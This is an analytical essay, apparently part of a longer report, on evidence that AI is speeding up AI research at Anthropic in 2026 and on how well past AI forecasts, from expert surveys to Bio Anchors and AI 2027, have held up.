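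According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the result depends on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Without them, the data could show a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's trend line through Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, but the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. A single 5.8-point jump would raise a year's growth to 19.4 points, 1.4 times the usual amount, even if the underlying pace had not changed. Growth at 1.9 times the usual rate would be about 26 points. thezvi accepts that a single jump could explain the public models' scores alone, but argues that the internal models rule it out.

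Estimates of the speed-up have varied with the models included:

| Estimate | Models included | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's, as of September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR | Anthropic's, including the newest internal models | 1.9 times |
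| METR | All developers' | 1.4 times |

(A system card is the technical document that a company publishes with a new model.)

Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across other reasonable choices in the analysis, and the lower end is hardly an acceleration. The 1.4 in the last row has two possible explanations. METR thinks the scores of Anthropic's early models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the figure from Anthropic's models alone may be the better guide. Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is right. Epoch AI's public index shows no second speed-up, but it cannot include models that companies keep private.

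In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI includes more coding and more tasks that require a model to act over many steps than Epoch AI's index does. If so, the AECI gives more weight to the work at which AI has improved fastest.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed, though, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure how far the speed-up extends to broader work.

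The estimate could be too high because the AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the earlier rate was 20% below the company's normal pace, for example, an apparent 1.9 would really be about 1.5. The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

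### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times, and if it has tripled, to 2.6 times.

The public argument for the 80% rests largely on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, since that growth did not speed up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the report, Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for research feedback.) METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and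 that AI's share has grown since.

An argument by elimination can miss a cause that nobody thought to list. Epoch AI attributed the earlier speed-up on its own measures to reasoning models. The shift to reasoning models cannot explain METR's result, because it had mostly happened before October 2025 and so is part of the baseline. But it shows that a new training method can speed up progress for a long time without AI doing any of the research. If Anthropic had found another such method, it would want to redact the details.

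Doubling the overall pace is also difficult because computing power would still contribute at its old rate. Suppose effective compute used to grow 11.25-fold a year, with a factor of 3 from algorithms and 3.75 from hardware and spending. Doubling the pace means squaring the yearly factor, to about 127. If hardware and spending still contribute 3.75, everything else has to contribute a factor of 34 instead of 3, which is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR says it expected no clear acceleration for a similar reason, because progress depends heavily on more computing power and research has diminishing returns.

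METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. METR is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding helps with only the first year of a five-year forecast.

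### Why workers can feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, people using its best internal model said on average that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Earlier answers were lower:

| Period or model | Self-reported productivity with AI |
|---|---|
| August 2025 survey | about 1.5 times |
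| Claude Opus 4.5 | median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times |

The first row comes from a survey of 132 engineers, which the Japanese technology writer HPかわさき describes in *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*. The second row covers only heavy users and comes from a summary that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong. The groups and questions differ, so the two rows don't show a reliable trend. Still, the reported gain rose about eightfold in fourteen months, while METR's best estimate of the pace of progress only doubled.

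Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if AI multiplied productivity by four, Anthropic would be as happy to keep its AI tools as to lose them all and have every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post calls that very unlikely. By the same test, the October poll would require twelve hours of work in each hour.

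Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In the August 2025 survey, such work made up 27% of the tasks that Claude helped with, and many of these were small fixes that nobody would have prioritized. If an engineer finishes ten such fixes in a morning, output per hour rises a lot, but the next model is hardly any closer. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work in its survey of 349 technical workers. The 1.4 to 2 times gains mentioned earlier are the reported gains in value.

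Even an honest twelvefold gain in labour would shrink on its way to faster progress. The assumptions used earlier for research feedback show how:

- Labour is a third of research effort and can moderately replace experiments, so twelve times as much labour gives 12^(1/3), or 2.3 times as much effort.
- Extra effort has diminishing returns. With λ at 0.6, algorithms improve 2.3^0.6, or 1.6 times as fast.
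- Algorithms provide about 45% of the growth in effective compute, so the overall pace rises by a factor of only 1.3.

If labour could replace experiments perfectly, the result would be 1.7. So on these assumptions, the twelvefold figure does not produce a doubling, even taken at face value. Either the assumptions understate what better algorithms contribute, or METR's central estimate is too high, or something besides AI labour is helping.

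### What trials and outside estimates found

The best-known evidence against trusting self-reports is a randomised trial with early-2025 tools. METR (2025) had experienced open-source developers work on their own code and decided at random when they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them faster.

The trial shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. It is weak evidence about the size of the effect in late 2026, because the tools have changed so much. METR called it a snapshot of one setting, and its February 2026 progress report described newer data on how AI speeds developers up. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment written before Mythos was released, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Those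 figures are far below the staff's own estimates, though they too rest on judgement and cover only engineering.

Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but the count needs interpreting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, argues that this means each researcher's total output more than doubled. For example, if coding is half of research and can partly replace the other half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

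Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A reader of his post said that, in their experience, a team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If AI cannot speed up half the work that each piece of code requires, a sensible team should produce at most twice as much code. Eight times as much would then mean that most of the extra code has little value.

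### Slower growth in real work

In Naam's data on daily work at OpenAI and Google, the length of tasks that AI completes grows far more slowly than benchmark trends imply, which seems to contradict METR.

The AECI measures how well Anthropic's best models do on a collection of tests with clear answers. Naam's figure, an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, measures how long a real task can be before AI becomes unreliable at it. A large difference between the two is plausible, because work that passes a test may still not be acceptable. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

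If reviewers reject half of all work that passes the tests, the success rate on real work cannot exceed 50% at any task length, however high the test scores. The 80% time horizon can start to lengthen only when the rejection rate falls. The actual rejection rate must be lower than that on short tasks, or AI at OpenAI would have no 80% horizon at all, but the example shows how benchmark scores can climb for a year while the length of real tasks AI can do reliably barely changes.

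The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. Staff tend to give AI harder work as it improves, while a benchmark's tasks stay fixed. Tasks that take a person an hour may vary greatly in difficulty, so if staff assign harder ones over time, the success rate for one-hour tasks can stay flat even as the models get better.

Naam and METR can both be right, because they studied different companies and faster research does not require AI to do long tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting people, and an assistant that is reliable for 16 minutes at a time can still be useful hundreds of times a day.

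Naam's evidence is stronger against a forecast that the pace will keep rising. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do three quarters of the work to make research four times as fast, and nine tenths to make it ten times as fast. The remaining work is likely to include the long, poorly specified projects on which he finds slow progress. METR saw some signs that AI will soon contribute more without human help, which would weaken his case.

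### What the companies have said about themselves

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of its progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. That version's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

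In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

McCandlish promised that the company would produce its own analysis within weeks. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not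 think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the one in the prospectus is partly a forecast, so it should not count as a second measurement confirming METR's.

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express reports that the company claims strong progress. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI asked other companies in November to publish how well their models predict text, as it had already done. But a sudden improvement in that measure would not show whether people or AI had caused it.

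### What this implies for the feedback exponent

Under the feedback equation, the growth rate is proportional to x^ε, where x is effective compute. If we know how much the growth rate and x have both risen, we can solve for ε:

ε = ln(rise in growth rate) / ln(rise in x)

The table is based on the assumptions that effective compute grew tenfold a year until October 2025, that the AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that feedback caused all of the acceleration. It compares the middle of METR's earlier period (December 2024) with the middle of the later one (April 2026). The last column shows how fast progress would be by October 2026 if it had followed the equation with the value of ε in that row.

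| Average acceleration since October 2025 | Rise in effective compute | Implied ε | Implied pace in October 2026, relative to the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 28-fold | 0.08 | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times | 35-fold | 0.11 | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 62-fold | 0.17 | 3.3 times |
| 3 times | 196-fold | 0.21 | 11 times |

METR estimated the pace in October 2026 at about twice the old rate, with 3 times as a plausible high value. The values in the lower two rows are higher than that, so an ε as high as 0.17 fits poorly. An ε of about 0.1 fits better, although it requires an average acceleration at the bottom of METR's confidence interval for the AECI.

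An ε of zero also fits. If Anthropic's staff adopted capable coding agents over a few months and research became twice as productive, k would have doubled once, and growth would then be exponential again at the new rate. METR's report is good evidence that AI now contributes to the pace of research at one company, which makes a positive ε more likely than it seemed a year ago.

The sign of ε is also uncertain because Anthropic kept adding chips throughout. Cunningham and colleagues' test would require a company to stop adding chips and see whether progress still accelerates, and no company has done this. Anthropic's results may not apply to the whole field, because METR found 1.4 across all developers.

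More data of the same kind would help. If ε is 0.11, the pace would reach about 3.7 times the old rate by October 2027, whereas after a one-off gain it would stay near twice the old rate. With an interval as wide as METR's was this time, those two figures could barely be distinguished.

Anthropic may complicate the comparison by deliberately slowing its own work. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The article objects that nobody outside the company can verify either measure. If Anthropic is carrying them out, they directly weaken the feedback loop, and forecasters who see slower growth in 2027 will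 need to know how much of the slowdown was deliberate.

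## Testing forecasting methods on dates that have passed

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled surprised many forecasters, including METR's own staff. How much this surprise should lower our trust in longer forecasts depends on how earlier ones turned out. The hindcasts of technology costs tested simple trends, but most AI forecasts also rest on judgement, and the longest records of expert judgement come from politics and economics.

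### Expert judgement at long lead times

From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts barely beat chance on average and did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner added that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

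How far ahead forecasts are useful depends on the question, though people often quote five years as a general limit. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, perhaps because a weapons programme takes many years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise.

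AI forecasts involve both kinds of subject. Large data centres take years to plan and build, so someone who follows the industry can predict some of the computing power that will be available in 2028. Outsiders get much less warning of a new training method.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for a larger record in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy of forecasts at least ten years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because many were too vague to check, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no reference forecast to show whether a correct forecast had been difficult. His review is therefore weak evidence either way about whether people can forecast ten years ahead.

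### One to three years ahead

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so nearly all the progress they expected over four years came in the first year. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested how well image recognition withstands deliberate attempts to fool it.

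Forecasters who had seen this miss did better. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt found that he and Metaculus users had been well calibrated about the June 2023 scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a panel of AI experts and superforecasters over about three years. In 2022 the experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. On three benchmarks, the experts had given a 21% to 44% chance of the scores that AI achieved, and the superforecasters had given 7% to 20%. The superforecasters' good judgement in other fields apparently did not make up for knowing less about AI.

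By 2025 forecasters' tendency to guess too low had shrunk, at least for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, who forecast what the best results would be at the end of that year. The last column shows the expected rise divided by the actual rise.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
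|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The median forecast beat a "no change" baseline on all five benchmarks, but only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and the baseline missed by 9. A straight-line extrapolation would have been a harder baseline to beat, but Epoch AI did not score one.

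The same people did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases in the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, and all three happened. Their average Brier score on those questions was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

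A good score over one year does not show whose long-range forecast to trust. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, if they disagree about what the benchmarks mean.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors*, came third in that survey. Her next forecast, made on 14 January 2026, was that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra writes that her forecast already feels "much too conservative", and guesses that the true figure at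 year-end will be above 100 hours.

Nearly all of the change comes from the growth rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. From there, the time horizon would reach about 22 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 197 days, and about 120 hours if it doubled every 89 days. Cotra had started from the slower trend and raised her forecast a little in case the faster one was real. An 80% interval would have needed to cover both trends, but she gave a 60% interval that did not cover both.

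The new forecast may never be scored. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon already ran from 5 to 66 hours, and only 19 tasks in the set were longer than eight hours. Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much at such lengths, because people usually split a month of work into smaller pieces.

Forecasters can make a long forecast easier to test by working out what should happen along the way. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6% and worked backwards from the predicted date to dated checkpoints. By September 2026, AI would have to make research engineers five times as productive and complete 90% of engineering tasks that take a person a few weeks.

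Anthropic's forecast is ahead of schedule by the first measure, since its staff put their own gain at about twelvefold in October. It seems to be far behind by the second, task length, since Naam's 80% time horizon for real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Differences between the companies and their ways of measuring can't explain a gap between minutes and weeks. Task length deserves more weight than informal polls.

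The sceptic also underestimated the pace of progress. Redwood Research extended METR's trend to a time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours early in the year, according to Naam. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The sceptical forecast may well still be right about the milestone.

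### Biological anchors after five years

Cotra's 2020 report is the best test of forecasting about five years ahead, because we can separately check the inputs behind her median of around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses an analysis by John Crox to compare those inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra estimated companies' willingness to spend and the price of computing power fairly accurately, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 1.3-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of threefold.

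That error compounds every year, so after five years the forecast of effective compute is too low by a factor of (3/1.3)⁵, or about 65. If one standard deviation of error in algorithmic progress is a factor of 1.5 a year, as in the earlier example of compounding errors, Cotra's estimate was about two standard deviations off. One case isn't enough to conclude that 1.5 is too small, but it is a reason to be wary of smaller values.

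The effect on the date is milder. Suppose computing power grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured. Effective compute then grows 4.7-fold a year with Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and 10.8-fold with Epoch AI's. The slower rate is 65% of the faster one on a logarithmic scale, so a wait of 33 years, from 2020 to 2053, would shrink to about 21 years and end in 2041. This check is rough because Cotra expected spending growth to slow eventually, but it agrees well with her 2022 revision to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model kept a low rate of algorithmic progress, added research feedback, and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

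Cotra relied mainly on a study that found the computing power needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year. She lowered the factor to 1.3 because she thought researchers could improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a transformative system. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and her choice of source accounts for the rest. Astral Codex Ten explains that algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that researchers had already found most of the easy gains on AlexNet.

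Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Readers could therefore have guessed that it was the weakest part of the forecast, though not in which direction it would be wrong.

Nobody can score her headline date yet, because AGI by her definition has not arrived. Astral Codex Ten calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but it is judging that date against other forecasts. We can score the inputs, but the threefold figure for algorithmic progress is one of several estimates that disagree widely.

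### Forecasts made decades ahead

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and over a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If forecasters say "in about twenty years" no matter when they are asked, their dates contain almost no information about AI.

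We can't measure the accuracy of AI predictions as a whole from those whose dates have passed. These look terrible, but only predictions that were too early can fail in this way. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. If someone else that year had predicted 2040, we couldn't judge their prediction yet.

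A correct forecast would also be hard to interpret. Anyone who applied the usual rule of thumb in 2012, that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, would have predicted 2027 to 2037, which overlaps with many current forecasts. If human-level AI arrives in that period, the rule will have been right by accident.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People still cite the mistaken result as evidence that expertise doesn't help.

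### How the AI Futures dates moved

For milestones that nobody has reached, we can still check how a forecaster's dates change as evidence comes in. The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full series of such dates. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, as happens when a distribution of dates has a long tail towards the distant future.

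When Lifland and his co-authors published later median dates, several newspapers mistakenly compared them with the year the group had previously called most likely, which made the change look larger. Lifland corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists the median dates he and Daniel Kokotajlo have given since 2018.

The milestones also differ. An automated coder can replace a company's human software engineers, and a superhuman AI researcher can also replace its human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland use "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The table gives their median dates.

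| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

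In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced the group's new model, which forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland, February 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Other ways of averaging gave 58% to 84%. The time horizon at 80% success was almost exactly on pace with the curve the scenario's authors had meant to publish, but at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained a mistake. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic objected that benchmarks and data centres had raised the average. The scenario's authors estimated that the speed-up of research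 from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the forecast dates earlier, by one to two years for the automated coder and by about a year and a half for AGI. The project had shortened its estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

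On 16 August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates slightly earlier and said they felt "somewhat more confident". The largest revision of the year came less than three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work, their version of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

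AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, according to a calculation from METR's figures. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, and his distribution was the most aggressive in the group.

A result with a 4% chance should occur about once in 25 tries, so one such surprise does not refute a model, though it does shift the odds between models. If a rival model had given the same result a 30% chance, the surprise would multiply the odds favoring that rival over Kokotajlo's model by 7.5. But the 1.7 is an estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI alone would account for a factor of only about 1.2, and the forecast from August might have been fine.

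Zvi, who blogs at thezvi, argues that many people who changed their dates in November were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting faster progress for months. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives this some support, as it had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in September. But forecasters had good reason to wait for outsiders to confirm a company's claims about itself.

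### When revisions are too large

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a consistent forecaster should revise their forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance and knows that next month's report will change this to either 60% or 20%. The two changes must be equally likely. If 60% were more likely, the forecaster would expect to raise the forecast, and should raise it now.

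Augenblick and Rabin measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. At the starting forecast of 40%, uncertainty is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. After the report, the forecast is equally likely to be 60%, with uncertainty of 0.24, or 20%, with uncertainty of 0.16. The average is 0.20, so the expected fall in uncertainty is 0.04. The forecast moves by 20 percentage points either way, and the square of that movement, 0.2², is also 0.04.

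This is always true for a consistent forecaster. Call the present probability p and the next one q. Because the average of q is p, the expected value of (q − p)² is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty comes to the same thing:

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

If p is the forecast probability, the remaining uncertainty is p(1 − p), which falls to zero when the question resolves. The squared revisions over the whole life of a forecast should therefore add up, on average, to the starting value of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Larger totals across many questions suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news, and smaller totals suggest that the forecaster underreacts.

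A single series can't prove either. If the report moves the forecast from 40% to 60%, uncertainty has not fallen, so all of the movement looks excessive even if the forecaster updated correctly. Movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average across both possible reports. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the squared revisions would have to total 5, twenty times the expected value, before we could rule out chance at the usual 5% level without further assumptions. That is equivalent to 125 revisions of 20 percentage points each.

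By this standard, the AI Futures revisions are unremarkable. In April 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by about mid-2028 at 50%. Suppose he had lowered this to 30% by January 2026 and returned to 50% in November (he published dates, so the 30% is a guess). His squared revisions would add up to 0.08, about a third of the total expected over the life of the forecast, and he would be as uncertain as when he started. A few more swings like this would begin to look like overreaction.

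The same reasoning applies to dates and gives a way to test a stated interval. A consistent forecaster's squared revisions to the expected date should add up, on average, to the fall in the variance of the date. If they soon exceed the forecaster's initial variance, the interval was probably too narrow.

METR's forecast of month-long tasks does badly on this test. Its 80% interval was two years wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 years and a variance of about 0.6 for a normal distribution. Within a year, newer data had moved the extrapolated date from mid-2029 to between early 2027 and mid-2028. Even the smallest revision in that range, one year, has a square of 1, well above 0.6. This is consistent with METR's warning that the interval left out most of the uncertainty.

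Lifland's dates for AGI moved much further. His median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 at the start of 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Including the smaller revisions between those dates, the squared revisions add up to about 270, the square of 16.5 years. His 2021 forecast allowed for that much movement, because it gave AGI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100, which implies a standard deviation of at least 19 years. The interval holds up well, although it was too wide to help with most decisions.

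Both calculations are rough because the rule applies to the average date, while forecasters publish medians, and a distribution that includes "never" has no average date. In addition, Lifland's 2021 figure was for transformative AI, a slightly different milestone from the later ones.

The rule does not apply to a group whose membership changes. In AI Impacts' surveys, the 50% date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system moved from around the middle of the century to the early 2030s between 2021 and 2023. Both revisions are large, but they may partly reflect changes in who answered.

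### How much the record can support

There are far fewer independent tests than forecasts. The five benchmark results for 2025 depended largely on the same few models, so a good or bad year for those models affected all five. Forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo attributed his February 2025 change to an argument by Lifland and another colleague, while Lifland thinks he moved his dates earlier in 2024 partly because he was spending time around people who expected AGI sooner.

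The revisions of November 2026 are an extreme case of forecasts that are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who made them as a small world, in which two of the most prominent, Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Most of them were reacting to the same heavily redacted report, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to many separate ones.

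Forecasts have also erred in both directions. They were too low for mathematics in 2022, revenue in 2025 and time horizons in early 2026. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its probability of full automation of AI research before 2028 because progress had not been unusually fast. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes experts more widely shifting towards shorter timelines in early 2025, longer ones later that year, and shorter ones again in early 2026.

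The errors have gone in both directions, which is a reason to widen the interval rather than move every date. They don't cancel completely, because forecasts of test scores have more often been too low, and forecasts of how long AI can work unaided on real tasks have more often been too high. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100, although its authors had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work.

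Two important forecasts come due in 2027. Redwood Research proposed counting Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI as wrong if AI clearly can't automate AI research by July, and Lifland and colleagues' AI Futures forecast of a superhuman AI researcher comes due at the end of the year. But the AI Futures forecast is conditional on nobody substantially slowing down, and Anthropic has since postponed training its next model. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by 2028, people will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

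## Working out how far ahead a forecast is useful

Too few long-range AI forecasts have reached their target dates to show how far ahead such forecasts are useful. A forecaster can instead estimate this from how much error is acceptable for the decision the forecast informs and how fast the error grows with lead time.

### From a tolerable error to a number of years

F is the largest factor by which the forecast can be wrong without the planner regretting the choice. To find F, the planner multiplies and divides the forecast by larger and larger factors until a different choice would have been better. A power company choosing the size of a substation may regret its choice if demand differs from the forecast by a factor of two. An agency deciding whether to hire permanent staff to test AI models may want the same staff even if effective compute turns out ten times larger or smaller than forecast.

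The other input is σ, the typical error in the yearly growth rate, in natural logarithms. If the same error recurs every year, the forecast is off by a factor of e^(σh) after h years. Setting this equal to F and solving for h gives

useful lead time = ln F / σ

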